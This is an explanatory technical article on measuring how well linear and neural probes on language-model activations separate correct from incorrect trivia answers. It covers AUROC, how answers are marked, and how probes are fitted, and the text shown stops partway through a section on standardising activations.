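# Measuring how well a base model's activations separate correct from incorrect trivia answers

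## What is measured, and where the measurement came from

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, tend to differ between factual questions it answers correctly and those it gets wrong. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. They usually test the probe on trivia questions and report the result as an AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Papers often treat that score as a measure of how much a model "knows about what it knows". Whether that interpretation is justified depends on the model, the questions, the activations the probe uses and, above all, what the probe has to predict, because papers use the same name for quite different tasks.

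### The model and the questions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. A *base model* has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An instruction-tuned model will normally answer a bare trivia question, but a base model may well continue the text with another trivia question, so experimenters put a few solved examples in front to set the pattern.

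Inside the model, text passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back in. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token is an *activation*. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) probes OPT-6.7b, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 20-token question therefore produces 640 activations in this model, of which a probe typically uses one. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

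The questions usually come from *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which gathered 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words, and a short example is "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" (dry ice). In a hand-checked sample of 200 pairs, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. This makes automatic marking possible, because for such answers the dataset also includes Wikipedia's alternative names as correct answers.

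Joshi and colleagues built the dataset as a reading test, with some 660,000 documents in which a system had to find the answers. Probing studies leave the documents out, so the model has to answer from whatever training stored in its parameters. This is called "closed-book question answering", a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). Trivia also suits probing because it can supply plenty of both right and wrong answers for a probe to learn from. For *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues picked datasets on which their models score in the middle range, with open-ended questions so that lucky guesses are rare.

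### The probe

Linear probes predate the current generation of language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied networks that classify images. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations to predict the image's class, and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Like a thermometer, a probe must not change what it measures, so it has its own weights, and training it does not alter the model.

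For a yes-or-no label the arithmetic is short. Write *h* for the activation. The probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training sets *w* and *b* so that the score comes out high for questions the model answered correctly and low for the rest. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score says how far along that direction an activation lies. A logistic function can turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1. There are several ways to find *w*, and they do not always agree.

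A layer cannot add information about the input, so everything a deep layer holds was already in the image or, here, in the text. Layers differ in how easily a linear classifier can extract that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the image file. Both contain the same information, but people can readily see the lion only in the photograph. A high score therefore shows that correctness is linearly readable at a particular layer and token. It does not show whether the model uses that direction when it answers, because the probe is not part of the model's computation.

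### AUROC, worked by hand

Take every possible pair made of one correct and one incorrect answer. The AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the correct answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number correct × number incorrect)

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are invented numbers. They make nine pairs:

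| | Incorrect, 0.6 | Incorrect, 0.3 | Incorrect, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Correct, 0.6** | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| **Correct, 0.4** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, and 7.5 / 9 is 0.83.

The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and textbooks usually start from the curve. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for accepting an answer moves. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 accepts one of the three correct answers and no incorrect ones; 0.6 accepts two correct and one incorrect; 0.4 accepts all three correct and one incorrect. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 5/6, which is again 0.83. The two definitions always give the same value, but the one about pairs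 is easier to think with.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.83, but a cut-off at 0.5 then rejects every answer and classifies three correctly instead of four. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say they use AUROC because it needs no threshold and stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. It does not measure calibration, that is, whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right, a limit that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

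Information about how often the model is right overall doesn't raise a probe's AUROC either. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a classifier that labels every answer as correct has 80% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair of correct and incorrect answers is tied.

With one answer per question, each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer comes from two different questions. For example, the correct answer might be about the capital of France and the incorrect one about a minor Olympic medallist. A probe can order that pair correctly just by detecting that the second question is harder, and the AUROC does not distinguish this from a signal about the model's own knowledge.

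### Three measurements under one name

Papers report such an AUROC for three different set-ups. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier probing studies in much the same way.

| Probe | Where it reads | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-answer | The last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything | Whether the answer the model goes on to give is correct |
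| Post-answer | A token in or after the answer the model has generated | Whether that answer is correct |
| Candidate-answer | A token after an answer the experimenter has supplied, such as "dry ice" or "liquid nitrogen" | Whether the supplied answer is correct |

The pre-answer probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt. Because the model runs from left to right, that activation is the same whatever the model writes next, so the probe has to give every answer to a question the same score. Suppose an experimenter samples 30 answers to one question from the model, and 20 of them are correct. The 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are all ties. Each tie earns half a point, so the probe scores 100 out of 200 on these pairs, and improving it can't change that. A post-answer probe could in principle score all 200.

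Orgad and colleagues call probing the end of the prompt "inherently inaccurate" on these grounds. The objection is sound for sampled answers but much weaker when the model always takes the most probable token, as it did in their own experiments. Each question then has only one answer, determined by the prompt, so the probe never has to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Probing there may still work less well in practice, because the answer's correctness may not be linearly readable at the end of the prompt even though the prompt determines the answer.

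Their results on TriviaQA support this. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 before the answer, 0.71 at the last generated token, and 0.85 at the exact answer token, the part of the response that gives the name asked for. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83. The exact answer token gave the highest AUROC in both models, but the order of the other two positions differed. A model's TriviaQA AUROC is therefore ambiguous unless the token position is also reported.

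Candidate-answer probes differ in a more basic way, because their labels do not depend on the model's ability to answer. A model may fail to produce "dry ice" and still have activations that distinguish "dry ice" from "liquid nitrogen" when both are supplied. Orgad and colleagues report cases in which the activations identify the correct answer while the model keeps generating a wrong one. A model can therefore have a high candidate-answer score and still answer poorly.

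The experimenter also chooses the wrong answers, and so determines how hard the task is. In a related test, Kadavath and colleagues asked models in words whether an answer was true. They point out that a model's own wrong answers are ones it found plausible, so they may lie close to its boundary between true and false, whereas answers from another source may be easier to classify.

### From P(IK) to open models

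Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic first posed the question in its present form and defined two quantities. *P(True)* is the probability a model gives to the statement that a particular answer is correct. *P(IK)*, for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The pre-answer probe developed from P(IK).

To label each TriviaQA question, they put ten solved trivia questions before it and sampled 30 answers. A question with 20 correct answers went into the training data 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know", so the target was in effect the model's success rate. They then added a small output unit, called a value head, to the model and trained it at the last token of the question. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the classifier built on their 52-billion-parameter base model reached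 an AUROC of 0.864, where the model "knows" an answer if more than half of its samples are correct.

Kadavath and colleagues obtained the 0.864 by fine-tuning the entire model along with the new head, so it is not strictly a probe result, though people still quote it as one. It measures how well a pretrained network can *learn* to predict its own success when all its weights can change. A probe on a frozen model measures what is readable after pretraining alone, which supports a narrower claim and is probably a harder test.

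The same paper raised the main objection to its own result, which is that the classifier might have learned only how hard each question is in general and nothing about the particular model. To check, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On questions that only one of the two answered correctly, that model gave the higher P(IK), but the gap was small, about 0.46 against 0.41 in one case. Some of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but question difficulty could still account for much of the 0.864.

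Azaria and Mitchell used statements instead of questions. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For most topics, they filled in a sentence from a table of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false version by swapping in the value from another row. They recorded the model's activations for each sentence, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. A similar classifier on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller text model, reached 54%.

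This is a candidate-answer measurement, but the paper also tests how well it carries over to statements the model writes itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 statements and applied the classifier to them. At the layer where accuracy had been 71%, it fell to 60%, or 66% after they adjusted the threshold on a held-out portion. The comparison is imperfect because the model's sentences were looser than the ones from tables, and some were hard to mark as true or false. For example, the judges labelled false a claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter. Even so, the drop is a reason to doubt that a score on supplied statements shows how well a classifier would catch a model's own errors.

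Kadavath and colleagues used company models and released no code, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out. Later groups used models whose weights anyone can download, left those weights unchanged, and continued to use TriviaQA. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes on models including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, at the token before generation and again at the end of the response. They mainly wanted to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, and used the probe for correctness as a baseline. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, used P(IK) almost unchanged, with 32 sampled answers per question and a logistic probe on the last layer's activation at the last token of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues simplified the method the most. They generated one answer per question at temperature zero, took one activation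 at the end of the prompt, and used the direction from the average "incorrect" activation to the average "correct" one.

Most of the models in that last study are instruction-tuned, and so are the two in the main comparison by Orgad and colleagues. The best-known early score, 0.864 in 2022, came from a base model, while many later scores came from tuned models. The 2022 score is about ten points higher than the 0.76 and 0.77 that Orgad and colleagues found at the end of the question, but this is not good evidence that instruction tuning lowers the score. The 2022 model was also six or seven times larger, the training updated its whole network, its labels came from a majority of 30 samples instead of a single answer, and its prompt held ten solved examples. Any of these could have affected the score, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

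### What people use the number for

Li and colleagues define a model's self-knowledge as its ability to recognise what it knows and what it does not. They say a system with this ability could decline a question instead of inventing an answer, look something up only when it needs to, or pass a hard question to another model. The pre-answer AUROC is the most relevant measure for these uses because they all require a decision before the model answers.

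Error detection requires the post-answer score. A probe is attractive for this mostly because it uses less compute than the rival approach, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. Kossen and colleagues put that approach at 5 to 10 generations per question, while a probe needs one generation and a little arithmetic. The sampling methods were still more accurate in their experiments.

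The base model's score also serves as a baseline for measuring whether instruction tuning weakens the signal, strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues studied pretrained models almost entirely, and warned that some of their methods might work less well after further training. An AUROC of 0.80 for an instruction-tuned model would show the effect of tuning only when compared with the AUROC of its base model, measured with the same kind of probe, the same questions and the same rule for marking answers.

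## Producing answers and marking them correct or incorrect

For pre-answer and post-answer probes, the experimenter has to create the labels by running the model on each question, isolating its answer and deciding whether that answer is correct. Papers often describe these steps in only a line or two of an appendix, but the choices made in them can change an AUROC by ten points or more with the same model and method under test.

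### From question to answer

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, gives one answer and one label per question. With sampling, the model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The experimenter can label a single sampled answer, or sample many and use the fraction that are correct as the label.

These rules measure different things, so they can label the same question differently without any of them being mistaken. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and three different wrong answers in 20% each. Greedy decoding will usually produce the right answer. The majority rule of Kadavath and colleagues counts the question as one the model doesn't know, because fewer than half the samples are right. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time.

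Sampling only one answer per question also limits the AUROC a pre-answer probe can reach. If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, a probe that predicted those probabilities perfectly would reach an AUROC of only 0.80, because whether each sampled answer is correct is partly random.

The next step is to find where the answer ends. Even with solved examples in the prompt, a base model tends to continue past its answer and invent another question and answer. Researchers usually cut the text at the first line break or at the words that open a new question. Without the cut, a marking rule may mark a wrong answer correct because the right name appears in the invented text. Cutting at the first full stop can remove part of the answer, turning "J. D. Salinger" into "J".

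Instruction-tuned models continue past the answer to explain it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 answers from three tuned models with a limit of 96 or 128 tokens, and 258 of the answers reached the limit and stopped mid-text. On TriviaQA, 27 of 300 answers reached the limit, 18 of them from Mistral-7B.

Before comparing an answer with the accepted ones, a program normalises both by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". "Dry ice." then matches "dry ice". A correct answer is still marked incorrect if it uses a spelling or name that isn't on the list, but TriviaQA avoids many of these errors by including alternative names from Wikipedia.

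Some responses contain no answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) counts a refusal as an error. Valjakka and colleagues don't, because "I am not sure" asserts nothing false. A third option is to drop refusals from the test. This choice can change the AUROC considerably. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 50 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. A probe separates the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, and scores every refusal lower than any answer. The AUROC is 0.75 if refusals are dropped, 0.85 if they count as errors, and about 0.54 if they are grouped with the correct answers.

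| Treatment of the 20 refusals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.75 |
| Counted with the wrong answers | 0.85 |
| Counted with the right answers | 0.54 |

Base models rarely refuse to answer after a prompt with many solved examples, so the choice of how to treat refusals matters most when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

### Four marking rules

The simplest rule, exact match, accepts an answer only if it equals an accepted answer after normalising. Substring match accepts any answer that contains an accepted one. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers developed for judging summaries, measures overlap in words. It looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes

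ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in that sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the accepted answer)

An answer is marked correct if its score reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. The fourth method gives the question, the accepted answers and the model's answer to a second language model, the judge, which marks the answer correct or incorrect.

The first three rules give different results even on an easy question. In this example, the question is what the common name for solid CO2 is, the only accepted answer is "dry ice", and the ROUGE-L cut-off is 0.3.

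| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ice. | accept | accept | 1.00, accept |
| Solid CO2 is commonly called dry ice, because it turns straight into gas without melting. | reject | accept | 0.24, reject |
| Dry ice or liquid nitrogen | reject | accept | 0.57, accept |
| Ice | reject | reject | 0.67, accept |

Nearly all of exact match's errors are correct answers marked incorrect. Substring match accepts correct answers that include an explanation, but it also accepts answers that hedge between two names, one of them correct. If it compares letters instead of whole words, it will also find "Mali" in "Somalia". On trivia answers, ROUGE-L rejects some correct answers because of their length and accepts some incorrect ones because they share a word with the reference answer.

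Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge with the labels of three human annotators on 200 answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave to questions from Google searches. According to the paper's table, 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge, and each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE-L as precise but prone to missing errors, which contradicts the table and the abstract. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers than these figures suggest.

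Valjakka and colleagues ran a larger study and also examined what should count as wrong. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered the same 300 questions, 100 of them from TriviaQA. One person marked all 900 answers and a second marked 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.81 overall and 0.80 on TriviaQA. They disagreed on 9 of 99 TriviaQA answers, so even human labels for short factual questions are not perfectly reliable.

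ROUGE-L's agreement with human labels reached a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48, even when Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-off that agreed best with those labels. That cut-off was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in published benchmarks, because many correct answers were long and so overlapped little with a short reference.

They then gave seven judges two definitions of an error. The first treats any claim that the accepted answer does not support as an error. The second requires a contradiction or a false specific detail. If the accepted answer is "Paris", the response "Paris, the capital of France" fails the first test and passes the second. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the change of definition had a large effect on TriviaQA:

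| Model that answered | Kappa, unsupported claims count as errors | Kappa, only false claims count |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.60 |

For two of the three models, the judge with the better prompt agreed with the first annotator about as well as the second annotator did. That prompt changed the definition, but it was also longer and set out a series of decisions, which might have explained the gain. Valjakka and colleagues therefore tested a short version that changed only the definition. Across all 900 answers, the short version raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, and adding the decision steps raised it to 0.74.

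A more capable judge did not remove the problem. Under the first definition, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had accepted across all three datasets. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, rejected 28 of them. A weak judge can instead accept wrong answers, as Llama-3-8B did with 117 of Mistral's 153 under the second definition. Readers of a paper therefore need to know the judge's prompt as well as its name.

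Even the better definition may not suit a probing study, because the human labels judge everything the model wrote, not just the fact the question asked for. Human labelers mark "Paris, founded in 1887" incorrect because the date is false, although the model has named the right city. An experimenter testing whether the model can recall the capital of France would mark that answer correct.

### What random marking errors do to AUROC

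Some marking errors are random, meaning they are independent of the probe's score given the answer's true class. A short calculation gives their effect. Let *a* be the share of cases labelled correct that are really incorrect, and *b* the share of cases labelled incorrect that are really correct. Suppose we draw one case from each labelled class.

With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) both labels are right, and the chance that the probe orders the pair properly is the true AUROC. With probability *ab* both labels are wrong, so the pair is back to front and the chance is 1 minus the true AUROC. In all other draws the two cases belong to the same true class, and the order is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

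observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Random errors therefore pull the AUROC towards 0.5, provided that *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. The size of the pull depends on the model as well as the marking rule, because *a* and *b* are shares of the labelled classes. Take a rule that rejects 5% of truly correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85. For 1,000 questions:

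| | Model with 50% accuracy | Model with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 500 | 900 |
| Correct answers rejected by mistake | 25 | 45 |
| All answers labelled incorrect | 525 | 145 |
| *b* | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The stronger model gives only 100 wrong answers, but the marking rule also marks 45 of its correct answers as incorrect, so nearly a third of its "incorrect" class is correct answers. Its probe's measured AUROC is nine points lower than the weaker model's, although the two probes have the same true AUROC and the marking rule is the same for both models.

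A lenient rule has the opposite bias. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, the observed AUROC stays at 0.85 for the model with 90% accuracy but falls to 0.74 for one with 10%. Exact match therefore tends to lower the observed AUROC more for the more accurate of two models, while substring match tends to lower it more for the less accurate one, so changing the marking rule could reverse their ranking.

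The counts in Valjakka and colleagues indicate realistic error rates. For the 300 Mistral answers, GPT-5-mini with the first definition wrongly rejected 117 and wrongly accepted 2. This gives *a* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.44, so a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear as 0.68. With the second definition, it wrongly rejected 32 and wrongly accepted 24, which gives *a* = 0.17 and *b* = 0.20, and the same probe would appear to score 0.72. Kappa more than tripled between the two prompts, but the AUROC would rise by only about four points. The rise is small because AUROC depends on errors in both classes, and the stricter first prompt puts many correct answers in the incorrect class but few incorrect answers in the small correct class. These figures assume random errors and pool three datasets, so they show only the rough size of the effect.

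An experimenter can also use the formula to estimate the true AUROC from the observed one. Checking 100 cases from each labelled class by hand gives estimates of *a* and *b*, and dividing the observed AUROC's distance from 0.5 by (1 − *a* − *b*) gives an estimate of the true distance. Errors in the estimates of *a* and *b* carry over to the result. In the example with 90% accuracy, checking 100 rejected answers by hand would give an estimate for *b* of 0.31, give or take about 0.09, which puts the true AUROC between 0.81 and 0.90. That shows the observed 0.74 is too low, but the range is too wide to tell two similar models apart.

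### When errors follow the length of the answer

The formula fails when marking errors depend on something that the probe can also detect, most obviously the length of the answer. When the accepted answer is one word, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 rejects every correct answer of six words or more. Valjakka and colleagues quote a response saying that the Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The response is correct but scores 0.10, because only one of its 19 words matches the accepted answer, "Melbourne".

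Suppose a probe detects only whether an answer is short. There are 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and half of each are short, so the probe's true AUROC is 0.5. A marking rule then rejects 20 of the 50 long correct answers and makes no other mistakes. Of the 80 answers labelled correct, 50 are short, and of the 120 labelled incorrect, 50 are short. A score that favours short answers now has an AUROC of 0.60. Random marking errors could not have caused this increase, since the formula shows that they leave a true AUROC of 0.5 unchanged.

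Janiak and colleagues show shifts of this kind on real data. They took six existing methods for spotting wrong answers and computed each one's AUROC twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. None of the six is a trained probe. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own answer, averaged over tokens, and length-normalised entropy does something similar over several samples. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are statistics of the model's activations that need no labels for training. These are the results on 3,842 TriviaQA questions, without solved examples in the prompt:

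| Method | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, judge | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.843 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.586 | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Eigenscore | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.851 | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| LogDet | 0.843 | 0.606 | 0.604 | 0.509 |

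On Mistral, semantic entropy ranks fifth when ROUGE-L labels the answers and first when the judge does. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowers perplexity's score by 22 points on Mistral but raises it by 6 on Llama. The gain would be expected if the judge simply makes fewer random errors. The loss needs another explanation, because random errors in the ROUGE-L labels could only have lowered perplexity's score of 0.843 on Mistral. Either the judge makes many more random errors than ROUGE-L, which is unlikely given the check against human annotators, or the ROUGE-L errors correlate with perplexity.

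The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 45.9%, for perplexity with Mistral on the Google search questions. The AUROC there falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 27 points, which is 45.9% of the lower AUROC.

Answer length is a plausible cause. Janiak and colleagues report that the mean and spread of answer length alone match or beat methods such as semantic entropy, and that repeating text can change an answer's ROUGE score even when the facts stay the same. Valjakka and colleagues also tested the same version of the Mistral model, and they describe its answers as longer than those of the other models. The prompts differed, though, so the length of its answers in one study is only indirect evidence of their length in the other.

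Probes can have the same problem. A post-answer probe uses an activation that may well reflect how much text came before it. A pre-answer probe uses an activation from before the answer is generated, but the prompt may already determine whether the model will reply with a name or a paragraph. If the marking rule is more likely to mark paragraphs incorrect, a probe can reduce its training loss by predicting which answers will be paragraphs.

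Using a judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the three best judges with the better prompt disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. To test whether the extra text was responsible, they took answers that both annotators had marked correct and deleted everything except the part that answered the question, which cut the average length from 48 words to 16. The share that GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected under the harsher definition fell from 53% to 23%. The extra text therefore caused many of these errors, but those that remained must have another cause.

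Length can also predict correctness when every label is right, for instance if a model gives longer answers when it has nothing to recall. That would be little evidence that the activations encode knowledge. Experimenters can measure the combined effect of this pattern and any marking errors related to length by computing the AUROC of answer length alone on the same labels. They can also compare only answers of similar length. Including solved examples in the prompt helps by keeping answers short, and all the marking methods are most reliable on short answers.

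### Who wrote the wrong answers

Candidate-answer probes avoid much of this because the supplied answers come with known labels, but a probe may learn to detect where an answer came from instead of whether it is correct. A natural design takes correct answers from the dataset's answer key and incorrect ones from the model's own mistakes, and the two sources can differ in style. The key might have "Dry ice", capitalised like a Wikipedia title, while the model produces "liquid nitrogen." in lower case with a full stop. A probe can separate the two classes perfectly using such differences, yet score 0.5 when it has to distinguish the model's own correct answers from its incorrect ones.

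Cleaning up the format doesn't fully solve this problem. The model assigned its own wrong answers a fairly high probability when it generated them, but it might rarely produce the answer key's wording. Activations could reflect this difference in probability even if the model has no information about which answer is true.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a version of this design in *LUMOS*. They study instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, to compare facts the models had seen in training with facts the models had not seen. For each question, they make one pair with the right answer and one with a wrong answer the model generated. If the model never erred in its 11 attempts, they pick the wrong answer at random from the remaining options. They train a logistic probe on the last token at each layer and keep the layer with the best AUROC on a development set.

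The questions are multiple choice, so right and wrong answers come from the same list of options, which weakens the confound. Some of it remains, because the wrong answer is usually one the model has chosen at least once. The difficulty of the pairs also changes with the model's accuracy. The probe has to separate the right answer from a random wrong option when the model always answers correctly, but from an error plausible enough for the model to choose when it sometimes fails. Ye and colleagues report no control for either effect. One control would be to take both answers from the model's own samples for the same question, although this only works for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Another is to take both from a source other than the model, as Azaria and Mitchell did with their tables of facts.

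The paper's best-known figure needs care for other reasons too. Its abstract says that models encode rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but express them only 54% of the time. The 84% is the average score the probe gives to correct answers in the test set, not an AUROC. A probe that returned 0.84 for every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84%, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The questions also come from sources other than TriviaQA. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote the questions on seen facts from web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers. The questions on unseen facts come from a news quiz called RealTime QA and from Wikipedia articles on current events.

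A second measurement in the same paper supports its claim better. Ye and colleagues also trained a classifier of the Azaria and Mitchell type, used it to score all four options of each question, and took the highest-scoring option as its prediction. This test uses no wrong answers sampled from the model, and guessing would be right 25% of the time for both the classifier and the model. On facts about names that appear only once in the training text, the classifier picked the right option 76% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose own answers were right 54% of the time. Part of that gap may come from sampling, because the 54% averages one greedy answer with ten random ones. The classifier could also have learned to recognise how Qwen writes, because Qwen wrote the wrong options.

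## Fitting the probe and estimating its AUROC

Once every question has an activation and a label, the experimenter fits the probe's weights and estimates how well the probe ranks held-out questions. The fitting method can change the AUROC even when the activations and labels stay the same. With a few hundred questions, the estimate also has a margin of error of about five points either way.

### Two ways to choose the weights

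The simplest probe uses the difference between the class means. Write *m*₁ for the average activation over the correctly answered questions and *m*₀ for the average over the rest. Then

*w* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

and a new activation *h* gets the score *w* · *h*. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also subtract the midpoint of the two means from *h* and divide by the length of *w*. Neither step changes the order of one probe's scores, so neither changes its AUROC. This method has no settings to tune.

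L2-regularised logistic regression searches for weights that predict the labels well without growing large. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability the probe gives to question *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if not. The method minimises

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + (*α*/2) ‖*w*‖²

The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to the true label. The second is a penalty on the squared weights, with strength *α*.

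Difference of means and logistic regression give different results when parts of the activation share noise. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 unit higher on average for correct answers, and the second has the same average in both classes. Both contain the same normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and the first also has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means puts all its weight on the first number and reaches an AUROC of 0.74. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.92. Logistic regression learns to do this subtraction if it has enough data and a light penalty.

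In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give the difference of means the same ability by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an activation vary together within each class. They prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. But with 4,096 numbers per activation, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 500 questions are too few even to make it invertible.

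When the penalty strength *α* is very large, a logistic probe is effectively a difference-of-means probe, because its weights stay close to zero and setting the derivative of the loss to zero makes them proportional to *m*₁ − *m*₀. When *α* is close to zero and some boundary separates the training data perfectly, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, as Marks and Tegmark note. Most logistic probes in the literature fall between these extremes.

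In practice, a logistic probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted logistic probes to activations from written-out reasoning and compared the weights with a direction almost identical to the difference of means. The median cosine between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The weights also changed more than the other direction did when the training questions changed.

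Directions separated by a large angle can still give similar scores. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classified true and false statements about equally well, but that shifting the model's activations along the difference of means usually had a larger effect on what the model wrote.

### What a small neural network adds

A neural probe with one hidden layer computes

score = *v* · max(0, *Wh* + *c*) + *b*

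Each row of *W* is a separate direction, and *v* combines the results. Such a probe can detect patterns that no single direction captures, such as a question being hard when exactly one of two features is present. It is also far more flexible, because with 100 hidden units and 4,096 inputs, training adjusts 409,801 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

Neural probes have so far shown little advantage over linear ones. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained pre-answer probes on TriviaQA and four other datasets, using both logistic regression and a 100-unit network, and reached the same main conclusions with each. They tuned the linear probe's penalty but fixed the network's settings in advance, so the comparison may understate what a network can do. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that its neural probe classified true and false statements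 less accurately than logistic regression did.

### Standardising and reducing the activations

Some numbers in an activation vary much more than others. A number with a large spread needs only a small weight to affect the score, so the penalty barely limits its influence. Standardising removes this advantage by subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The experimenter has to compute both from the training questions and apply the same values to the test questions.

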